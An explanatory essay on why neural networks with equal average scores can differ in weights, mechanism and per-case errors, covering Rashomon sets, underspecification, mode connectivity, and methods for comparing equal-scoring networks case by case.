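# Why networks with the same average score can work differently inside, and how to choose among them

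## What an average score records and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The function contains many adjustable numbers. Developers choose its general form, use an automatic procedure called training to set the numbers, and judge the result by its average performance over many examples. Many different networks can reach the same average. They may fail on different examples, or agree on every example anyone has tried but give different outputs on a new kind of input. A developer who has several such networks can usually use only one, and their average scores give no reason to prefer any of them.

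### Networks, cases and scores

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A small network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). The first table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into a list of intermediate values, one for each hidden unit. A fixed function σ, called the activation, acts on each value separately, and a second table of weights, W₂, combines the results into the output. Larger networks stack many such layers.

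A test case, whether used for training or evaluation, is an input paired with the output the developer wants for it. The loss on a case measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which way to change each weight to lower the average loss on a batch of training cases, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) studies three standard sources of chance in this process: the random starting weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) notes that they usually learn the effects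 of such arbitrary choices only after training.

Held-out data are cases that developers keep out of training and use to check the finished network. If they come from the same source as the training cases, they are also in-distribution data. Shifted data come from a source that differs from the training source in a known way, such as medical images from a different make of scanner. A stress test evaluates behaviour that the in-distribution average does not measure, often by using shifted data.

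If a network has loss ℓᵢ on case i, its average score over n cases is (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ. If each case instead scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same formula gives accuracy, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. The case profile is the list of individual losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ. Networks with equal accuracy can have different average losses. If one network gives the right label a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both answer correctly, but most training losses have different values for the two.

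### How much averaging discards

Suppose a network gets eight out of ten cases right. The two errors can fall on any of (10 × 9)/2 = 45 pairs of cases, so 45 case profiles share the score of 80%. This number grows very quickly with the size of the test. With 10,000 cases and 90% accuracy, the 1,000 errors can fall in so many ways that identifying one profile takes about 4,680 bits, or answers to about 4,680 yes-or-no questions. The score itself has only 10,001 possible values, from 0 to 10,000 cases right, so recording it takes at most 13.3 bits.

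This count includes every profile the score permits, however unlikely training is to produce it. In practice, some profiles are far more likely than others, since almost any competent network gets the easy cases right, but the score alone cannot rule out the unlikely ones. Much the same is true of losses that vary continuously, where the average gives only one equation in n unknowns.

Averaging also lets gains and losses cancel. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) constructs three situations in which a system answers the same 100 questions under two conditions and gets the same mean score. In the first, no question changes. In the second, 50 questions improve by 0.20 and 50 worsen by 0.20. In the third, no question changes, but ten have a high expected loss of 0.80 both times. The mean change is zero in all three, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Cancelling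 also occurs in practice. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes tests in which adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions made some of the language models' answers worse and others better. Reynolds reports that in those data, the median net change across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median of the average change per question, ignoring direction, was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The pairings share questions and related models, so they are not 32 independent confirmations that large changes in individual answers can leave the mean nearly the same.

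Every evaluation produces a case profile, but most evaluators discard it. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the same complaint and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. Without such records, an outsider who wants the profile has to run the whole evaluation again.

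### Groups of cases, and what "prioritising" means

A plain average gives every case the same weight, so a network can do badly on a small group of cases without lowering its score much. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy sharply, so the score depends on the mix of cases as well as on the network.

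An average score limits how high the error rate can be within a group of cases, but the limit is weak for small groups. If the overall error rate is ε and the group makes up a share p of the cases, the group's error rate can be as high as ε/p, or 100% where ε/p exceeds one. A network with 90% accuracy could therefore be wrong on every case in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases or less.

People often describe such a pattern by saying that a network prioritises some cases over others. Here, this means that it has lower loss on a subset of cases, and higher loss on the rest, than another network with the same average. Suppose two networks are tested on 10,000 cases, including a subset of 1,000. One errs on 10% of the cases both inside and outside the subset. The other makes no errors inside it and 1,000 outside, an error rate of 11.1% there. Both score 90%, but the second prioritises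 the subset. This pattern results from training, not from a choice by the network, and the higher loss elsewhere follows from holding the average fixed. The comparison doesn't prove that a trade-off was unavoidable, because a third network might do better on both parts. A specialist is a candidate that shows an extreme form of the pattern, doing very well on some cases and poorly on others.

### How far two equal scores can disagree

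The disagreement rate of two networks is the share of cases on which they give different answers. Suppose both have error rate ε. Wherever their answers differ, at least one network is wrong, so the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, 2ε. It equals 2ε if they never err on the same case, which is possible when ε is at most one half, and it is zero if they give the same wrong answers on the same cases. Two networks with 90% accuracy on 10,000 cases can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2,000 of them.

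With two possible labels, the disagreement rate is exactly 2(ε − b), where b is the share of cases that both networks get wrong. If their errors were independent, b would be ε², and the two networks above would disagree on about 1,800 cases. With more labels, the rate still cannot exceed 2ε, but two networks can give different answers even if they get exactly the same cases wrong. For example, one might read a handwritten 7 as a 1 and the other might read it as a 9.

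*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a slightly more general bound. If the best classifier has error rate ε and a competitor's exceeds it by at most a tolerance τ, the two disagree on at most 2ε + τ of the cases. The paper's smallest example reaches this limit. A hundred points sit in four clusters of 25 at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners carry the same label. A classifier that draws a single straight line can get at most three corners right. Four such classifiers each miss a different corner, so all four score 75%, any two of them disagree on 50 points, and on each of the 100 points at least one classifier disagrees with the others. Measuring accuracy more precisely would not help choose among the four, because they are exactly tied.

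The bound tightens as accuracy rises, so two networks that are each 99.9% accurate can disagree on no more than 0.2% of the cases. Even so, a more accurate kind of network may show more disagreement in practice. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this can happen because a model flexible enough to fit the data better has a more intricate boundary between its answers, and small changes in training can shift that boundary in more places. This is compatible with the bound, which only limits how much networks can disagree. Only comparing their actual profiles can show how much they do.

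### Three kinds of difference

Networks with the same average score can differ in their weights alone, in their mechanism, or in how they score on individual cases. These differences call for different responses and are easy to confuse.

Two networks can differ in their weights and still compute the same function for every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. The simplest is to reorder the hidden units, along with their incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂. If the matrix P does the reordering, W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) equals W₂σ(W₁x) for any input x, because the activation σ treats every unit alike. A layer of d units has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Some activations allow other changes too. ReLU passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a developer can multiply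 a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor for each hidden unit, on top of the d! orderings. This scaling fails for tanh, another activation, but a developer can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. No test of behaviour could distinguish networks that differ only in these ways, and a user has no reason to care which one is in service. Comparing two networks' weights number by number is therefore a poor way to find out whether they differ in anything that matters.

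A network's mechanism is the computation that turns an input into an output. Two networks can give the same answer on every test case but reach it differently. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was very good at recognising ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. A network that relied on the horse's shape could match it on every test image that carried the watermark. Black and colleagues describe two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every point. The explanation for one model's decisions pointed to gender, while the explanation for the other's pointed to income and tax payments. Such explanations are evidence about a mechanism, but they can mislead. Apicella and colleagues, who compare them across networks, state that they do not treat them as showing what causes the output.

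Networks that work differently inside often also give different answers on inputs nobody has tried. If two networks divide the space of possible inputs differently, they give different answers on at least one input, which the test set may not contain. But two mechanisms can also compute exactly the same function, as two methods of long multiplication do, and then no input will reveal the difference.

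Networks with the same average score can have different case profiles, meaning that they get different test cases right. The evaluation records already show this difference, if they were kept. The bound of 2ε limits only this one of the three kinds of difference, and it does not apply to how two networks behave on shifted data.

Existing terms only partly match this division. Black and colleagues use "predictive multiplicity" for differing answers and "procedural multiplicity" for differing internals. Apicella and colleagues also treat the number of good solutions as a separate quantity, and found in their experiments that a larger number did not necessarily go with more disagreement.

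### The near-optimal set and underspecification

The near-optimal set contains every network f of a given kind whose average loss L(f) is within a stated tolerance τ of L*, the lowest average loss that any network of that kind achieves, so that L(f) ≤ L* + τ. Researchers usually call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon Effect" for the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. He reported that 100 runs of one small neural network on simple three-dimensional data, each with new random starting weights, produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later formalized the idea as a set in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018).

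Membership in the set depends on the tolerance, τ, which someone has to choose. Marx and colleagues advise making τ large enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in actual use, since a tiny lead on the available data may be luck. Ganesh and colleagues let the developer require similar scores on several measures at once, so that two networks with the same accuracy but very different losses, for example, need not count as equals.

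*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with equally good held-out averages. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. The set of networks with near-optimal averages may include some that gradient descent would never find, so a large set does not by itself prove that a procedure is underspecified. Which of these networks training tends to return depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the set may well contain a network that behaves as the developer wants on shifted data, but that a procedure responding only to the in-distribution average may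 return a different one.

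## Why training on an average leaves many networks possible

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights only according to their effect on the average loss, so it does not correct differences that leave the average unchanged. Some weight changes lower the loss on certain cases and raise it by the same total on others. Some change the output only on inputs missing from the training data. Others, such as reordering the hidden units, do not change the output on any input. Models with only a few weights can show how each kind of change works.

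### Trade-offs between cases

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the individual cases, ∇L = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ. Gradient descent stops where this average is zero. The individual gradients may all be zero there, or they may be nonzero and cancel. If they cancel, a small change to the weights can still lower the loss on some cases while raising it on others.

Suppose a training set includes the same photograph twice because two people labelled it, one with a 0 and the other with a 1. The network must give both copies the same prediction, c. If the loss is absolute error, the two losses are c and 1 − c for any c between 0 and 1, so their mean is always 0.5. The gradients with respect to c are +1 and −1 throughout this range, so they cancel. With small steps, a training run that starts with c below 0 will stop close to 0, and one that starts with c above 1 will stop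 close to 1. The resulting networks have the same average loss on these two examples but favour different labels.

With squared error, a prediction c has losses c² and (1 − c)² on the two cases, with gradients 2c and −2(1 − c). The gradients sum to 4c − 2, which is zero only at c = 0.5. This prediction alone minimizes the total loss, so cancelling gradients do not guarantee that several solutions tie for best.

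Many solutions become possible again if the developer accepts an average loss slightly above the minimum. If c = 0.5 + s, the two squared errors are 0.25 + s + s² and 0.25 − s + s², with a mean of 0.25 + s². Moving c from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the mean only from 0.25 to 0.26, but changes the individual losses from 0.25 each to 0.36 and 0.16. The same happens at any smooth minimum where the individual gradients cancel without all being zero. A small step in a suitable direction changes the individual losses roughly in proportion to its length, but changes the average only in proportion to its length squared. Even a small tolerance can therefore allow networks with noticeably different losses on individual cases.

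Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured cancellation in language models with between 14 million and 472 million weights. Their cases are single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts. They recorded how each token's loss changed between one training step and a step twice as far into the run, and calculated

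D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|.

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. Early in training, the average loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, and during this slowdown D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the average equals the typical size of the individual changes multiplied by 1 − D, so the rise in D alone slowed the fall in average loss by a factor of ten. The individual changes shrank by a factor of only 1.5, so most tokens' losses were still changing while the average barely moved.

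These measurements show that trade-offs are common during training, but they track individual runs, so they do not show how many different endpoints training could have reached. Mircea and colleagues also found that larger models reached a lower loss before slowing down and improved faster afterwards. This suggests that extra weights can relieve some of the conflict, though they cannot help with the photograph that has two labels.

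### Directions the data leave open

Networks can also differ when no training cases conflict. Suppose a model predicts a number from two features by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ might measure how strongly a picture shows the shape of a horse and x₂ how much grass is in the background. If the two features are equal in every training case and the target is their shared value, the model fits every case perfectly when w₁ + w₂ = 1, whatever the individual weights are.

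The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the loss has the same gradient with respect to both weights, and each step adds the same amount to each. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore never changes. From (0, 0), training must end with two equal weights that add up to 1, which are (0.5, 0.5). From (1, −1), the difference stays at 2, so training ends at (1.5, −0.5). Held-out cases from the same source also have equal features, and both models predict them perfectly. They differ once the features come apart:

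| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Output with weights (1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the developer wants a horse detector that ignores grass, the right weights are (1, 0), which neither run reached. A run starting from (0.5, −0.5) would have reached them, but the training data gives no reason to choose that start. Starting from zero gives the solution with the smallest weights, which is a common inductive bias but not the one the developer needs here.

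Real features are rarely exactly equal, but the example changes little if they are close. Suppose x₁ and x₂ typically differ by 0.01 and the target is x₁. Only (1, 0) now fits perfectly, but (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) both miss the target by only half the difference between the features, a mean squared error of 0.000025. Gradient descent would eventually reach (1, 0). But if the features have a typical size of about 1, it corrects the balance between the weights tens of thousands of times more slowly than it corrects their sum, and most developers would stop long before then. D'Amour and colleagues describe this problem in genetic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so data from one population may give little reason to put weight on one variant rather than its neighbour. In another population, the same variants may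 occur together less often.

The same freedom exists inside a network, because each layer receives its inputs from the layer before. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers whose inputs fill only some of the available dimensions. In the two-feature example, the training inputs all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Adding to w₁ and subtracting the same amount from w₂ moves the weights at right angles to that line, so the output stays the same for those inputs but can change a lot for others. Neighbouring pixels in an image have similar brightness, so a hidden unit with no connection to one pixel can often recover its value from the rest. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that networks can have large families of nearly equivalent solutions even if their design rules out exact symmetries such as reordering. Their proofs assume that the inputs lie exactly in a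 flat subspace, which is only approximately true of real data, but they report similar results when they relax this assumption.

### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to show how much a forecast can depend on something the data leave open. The model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which someone stays infectious. New infections minus recoveries give the rate of change in the number infected:

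dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side is approximately (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference quite precisely from early case counts, but we can learn almost nothing from them about β and D separately.

Once susceptible people become scarce, the separate values matter a great deal. Infections peak when new infections equal recoveries, which happens when S/N falls to 1/(βD). The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.1 per day. Three of the pairs that match this rate give the following peaks in a city of a million people:

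| D (days) | β (per day) | People infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | about 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.30 | about 63,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | about 300,000 |

Holding out some of the early case counts as a test would not show which pair was right, because all three pairs predict them about equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the result depended on the initial guess for D. Different guesses led to forecasts that matched the early data but whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

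The gradient explains why the initial guess matters so much. A small increase in β raises the growth rate by the same amount, while a small increase in D raises it by only about 1/D² times that increase. If D is 20, each step of gradient descent changes β by 400 times as much as D. Training therefore corrects the growth rate almost entirely through β and leaves D close to the initial guess. Collecting more case counts from the same early weeks would do little to correct D, but recording how long patients stay infectious would measure it directly.

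### A shift that harms only one network

The epidemic model has two unknowns and is not a neural network, but D'Amour and colleagues prove a related result for random-feature models. These are networks with one hidden layer whose first table of weights, W₁, keeps its random starting values. The mathematics is tractable because training adjusts only the output weights, and the network's output depends linearly on them.

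Two seeds give two different versions of W₁. In large networks of this kind, the effects of individual random weights average out, so both networks have almost the same error on in-distribution data. D'Amour and colleagues then move the average of the inputs in a direction chosen to increase the first network's error. This roughly triples that error but has little effect on the second network's.

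The two-feature models show how this can happen. Adding an amount a to x₁ and subtracting a from x₂ leaves the output of the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, but changes the output of the model with weights (1.5, −0.5) by 2a. With many input dimensions, it is easy to find shifts that affect two networks differently, because independently chosen random directions are usually almost at right angles. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically around 0.01. A shift aligned with the random part of one network's weights will therefore usually have little effect through the random part of another's.

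Constructing the shift requires knowing one network's weights, so the result shows how far two networks with equal scores can diverge, not how far they usually do. An ordinary change, such as a new make of camera, might affect both equally. In the deep-learning experiments that accompany the proof, networks trained from different random seeds also differed under less contrived changes.

### Separate regions of low loss

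The competing models in all of these examples compute different functions. Reordering a network's hidden units, however, rearranges its weights without changing the function it computes. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^55109 such orderings for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with a point on the ground for each possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill. In the early days of neural networks, many worried that it would get stuck in a shallow valley with a poor score, but Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, noted that repeated runs of large networks gave very similar test performance. They related the landscape to a model from the physics of magnets, in which low points far above the global minimum become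 exponentially rarer as the system grows. They acknowledge that the argument assumes independence between quantities that are strongly dependent in real networks, although their simulations showed similar behaviour. The argument helps explain why different runs reach similar averages, but it does not imply that they reach similar functions.

A network with two ReLU units shows how reordering units creates separate regions of low error. It computes f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Swapping the units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, every weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. A fraction t of the way along, it outputs (1 − 2t)²x. If the target is x, the error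 is therefore zero at both ends of the line and higher in between.

Ainsworth and colleagues measure such hills with the loss barrier, the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the test inputs for the small network are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the barrier is 1, which equals the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The barrier is this high even though the two endpoint networks give the same output for every input.

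### Paths between the regions

A hill on the straight line does not rule out a way around it. With only two hidden units, there is no error-free path between the two orderings in the example. A third unit with an outgoing weight of zero makes one possible:

1. Change the spare unit's incoming weight to 1. This has no effect yet, because its outgoing weight is zero.
2. Gradually move the first unit's outgoing weight to the spare unit. Both compute ReLU(x), so their total contribution stays the same.
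3. Now that the first unit is idle, change its incoming weight to −1 and gradually move the second unit's outgoing weight to it.
4. Change the idle second unit's incoming weight to 1 and move the spare unit's outgoing weight to it.

The first two units have now swapped places, and the network has computed f(x) = x throughout. One unnecessary unit connected two separate regions, which suggests why low-loss paths should be easier to find in large networks.

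In practice, researchers search for such paths by optimisation. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a common method, which joins two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ by the curve

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂.

Training keeps the endpoints fixed and adjusts ψ to bend the curve so that the loss stays low along it. Researchers call two networks mode connected if a low-loss path joins them, and linearly mode connected if that path is straight.

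*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that straight paths between the raw weights of two networks usually fail, but often work after a developer accounts for symmetries. One of Ainsworth and colleagues' matching methods reorders the hidden units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. It takes seconds to minutes and does not need the training data. For sufficiently wide versions of ResNet, a family of image classifiers, it removed the barrier between networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the much larger ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

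This success depends heavily on width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, report that barriers between CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary or double width remain large even after matching. The matching method may have missed a suitable ordering, since it can try only a tiny fraction of them, or symmetries other than reordering may also matter. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found evidence that other symmetries do matter. When they allowed more general transformations, they found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. These included versions of GPT-2, an early language model.

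Even successful matching does not show that two networks compute the same function. Kiss and colleagues matched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that were 16 times the ordinary width, then moved each network's weights a tenth of the way towards its partner's. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about 18 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Moving towards a random point produced no gain. Since accuracy changed along the path, the networks on it do not all give the same answers, though they belong to one connected region of low loss.

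### Why a region is not an algorithm

Low-loss regions don't correspond one-to-one with ways of solving the task. The networks with swapped ReLU units occupy separate regions but carry out the same computation. A single region can also contain models that work differently. In the two-feature example, every point on the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5) fits the training data perfectly, but the models along it rely on the features to very different extents.

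Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested the connection between regions and mechanisms in larger networks. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, with its position indicating the picture's label, and trained some networks on these pictures and others on the originals. Moving the boxes at random sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with them, but not of the others. A simple curved path of low loss still joined the two kinds of network, but no straight path did, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units.

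On this evidence, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks after allowing for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features of the input. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. They point out that networks relying on different features can still be joined by such a path, as in the two-feature example, because a straight path of solutions joins any two solutions of a system of linear equations. They define a mechanism only by which changes to the input do not increase the loss, so two different computations count as the same mechanism if the same changes leave the loss no higher.

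The conjecture is hard to apply to networks of ordinary width. A large barrier that remains after matching two networks does not prove that they rely on different features, because another ordering or symmetry might remove it, and nobody can check them all. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can join by a straight low-loss path, but training does not normally produce them.

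A single point in the landscape can also combine parts of several algorithms. The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* discusses small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. These networks first memorise their training cases and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and other researchers examined the weights during training and found that a method that also works on new cases begins to form almost immediately, while memorisation still determines nearly all of the output. The essay concludes that the landscape's visible shape mainly reflects whichever algorithm currently affects the loss most.

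One reader of the essay objected that a region should include only weight settings that symmetries can turn into one another. Under that definition, each mixture of memorisation and the general method has its own region, and a network passes through many regions as it learns. The disagreement is largely about what to call a region. Researchers usually measure low loss and connecting paths, and neither is enough to identify an algorithm.

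### What a perfect score would settle

The usual losses are never negative, so if a network's average loss is zero, its loss on every case must also be zero. A zero average loss therefore removes trade-offs between the cases it covers. Perfect accuracy does not fully remove them, because networks with equal accuracy can still have different losses.

The other freedom remains even when the score is perfect. Both two-feature models have zero loss on every training case and every held-out case from the same source. Larger networks usually have far more room to differ. If a network with a million weights exactly fits 50,000 cases, each with a single number as its target, it satisfies 50,000 equations in a million unknowns. There are then at least 950,000 independent directions in which a very small change to the weights has, to a first approximation, no effect on those outputs. Symmetry explains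 only a small share of these directions, because rescaling ReLU units gives one per hidden unit, and a network of this size might have a few thousand units.

Networks with perfect training scores can perform very differently on new data. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) compares two image classifiers with 100% training accuracy. One started from ordinary random weights and got 76% of the test cases right. The other was trained to memorise random labels before it was trained on the true ones, and it got only 48% right. Further training on small batches would not have improved either network, because at a perfect fit the gradient is zero for each case and therefore for any batch. When a solution only balances conflicting cases, each batch still changes the weights.

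*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) used the same kind of deliberately bad start and found that it lowered test accuracy by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The damage disappeared when the researchers added three common techniques: training on altered copies of the images, carrying over part of each step into the next, and penalising large weights. A perfect training score therefore does not rule out a poor solution, although ordinary training methods tend to avoid such solutions.

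In these experiments, held-out data were enough to identify the worse network. A perfect held-out score would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't measure how a network handles inputs that the source never produces, such as a horse without grass. Testing every possible input would fully determine the function, but this is feasible only for the smallest problems. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, there are 2^784 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10^236.

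## Comparing equal-scoring networks case by case

Comparing the case profiles of two equal-scoring networks is easy, since it only requires both networks' answers to the same cases. The result is harder to interpret, because two training runs that differ only in their seed disagree on many cases. A developer needs to know how much disagreement to expect from the seed alone before treating any of it as meaningful.

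### Tabulating the results

The developer runs networks A and B on the same cases, saves every answer, and counts the cases that both get right, only A gets right, only B gets right, and both get wrong. A case is split if exactly one network gets it right. A's lead in accuracy is the number of split cases A gets right minus the number B gets right, divided by the total number of cases. If the networks have the same accuracy, each gets the same number of split cases right, but that number could be zero or large.

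Suppose A and B each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. Each makes 100 errors, so the number of errors they share determines the rest of the table. If their errors were unrelated, B would get about a tenth of A's 100 errors wrong too, so they would share about 10. Real networks usually share far more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question. For models with similar accuracy p, the difference between their results on a question usually had a variance close to p(1 − p). This difference is 1 or −1 when only one model is right and 0 otherwise, so if two models have the same accuracy, its variance is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. At 90% accuracy, that is 0.9 × 0.1, or about 90 questions in 1,000.

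| | Identical errors | Typical language models | Unrelated errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 855 | 810 | 800 |
| Only A right | 0 | 45 | 90 | 100 |
| Only B right | 0 | 45 | 90 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

With two possible answers, the disagreement rate equals the share of split cases, where one network is right and the other is wrong. The rate can be higher if there are more possible answers, because both networks can be wrong but give different answers. The developer therefore needs each network's answers, not just a record of which were right.

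In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on each of 13 language tasks with five different seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% and varied little between seeds. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 94.78% of the questions and were both right on 82.44%. The two runs therefore gave the same wrong answer to 12.34%, which is more than four-fifths of each run's errors. They disagreed on 5.22%, but would have disagreed on about 25% if their errors had been unrelated.

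The same arithmetic can expose mistakes in published figures. On another task, MRPC, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.34% but say that both runs in a pair were right on only 52.33% of cases. These figures can't both be correct, because two networks that are each wrong on 9.66% of cases must both be right on at least 80.68%.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A developer with many networks could make a table for every pair, but Marx and colleagues define two measures that summarize the whole near-optimal set. Both start from a baseline network h₀, normally the one the developer would otherwise use. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single other member of the set S:

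δ = max over h in S of (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member of the set disagrees with h₀:

α = (1/n) Σ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The two formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. Discrepancy counts changes from a single competitor, while ambiguity allows a different competitor for each case, so ambiguity is always at least as large. In the earlier example of four straight-line classifiers on a square, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

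Marx and colleagues calculated discrepancy and ambiguity for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that developers use to predict who will reoffend. They allowed competing models to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best. Discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity was 44%, which is the share of people whose prediction could change depending on which of these models was chosen.

These figures cover every linear classifier in the set, which Marx and colleagues could search exactly with integer programming. Nobody can search all the near-optimal versions of a large neural network this way, so developers train a sample of networks, which gives only a lower limit on either measure. Sampled ambiguity also depends heavily on sample size, so it means little without the number of networks. If 95% of training runs get a yes-or-no case right, two runs have a 9.5% chance of disagreeing on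 it, but 50 runs have a 92% chance of at least one disagreement.

### Networks find the same cases hard

In the table above, the typical language models share 55 errors. If each model's 100 errors fell at random, they would share 10 on average, and usually between about 7 and 13, so chance cannot explain 55. But this does not show that the two models have anything unusual in common, because the same cases tend to be hard for networks in general.

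Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly. Throughout training, this share was close to 0 or 1 for most images, meaning that nearly every copy got the image wrong or nearly every copy got it right. If each copy's errors had fallen on images at random, the shares would have clustered around the copies' average accuracy. As accuracy improved, the shares for individual images moved from near 0 to near 1, and the copies learned the images in much the same order.

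Hacohen and colleagues found the same pattern in other image collections and in a text task. It persisted when they trained groups of networks on separate samples from the same source. More powerful kinds of network learned the images that weaker ones could learn before learning others. The pattern disappeared on some artificial images, although networks learned to classify them well, and it also disappeared when the labels were random. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned real images in a different order from neural networks. The shared order therefore seems to depend on both the networks and the structure of natural data.

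A short calculation shows how shared difficulty produces shared errors. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get case i wrong. Two runs with independent seeds both get it wrong with probability εᵢ². Averaged over all cases, the expected share of shared errors is

b = (1/n) Σ εᵢ² = ε² + Var(εᵢ),

where ε is the average error rate and Var(εᵢ) measures how much difficulty varies between cases. If all cases are equally hard, the variance is zero and b is ε², as in the column for unrelated errors. If some cases defeat every run and the rest defeat none, the runs share all their errors.

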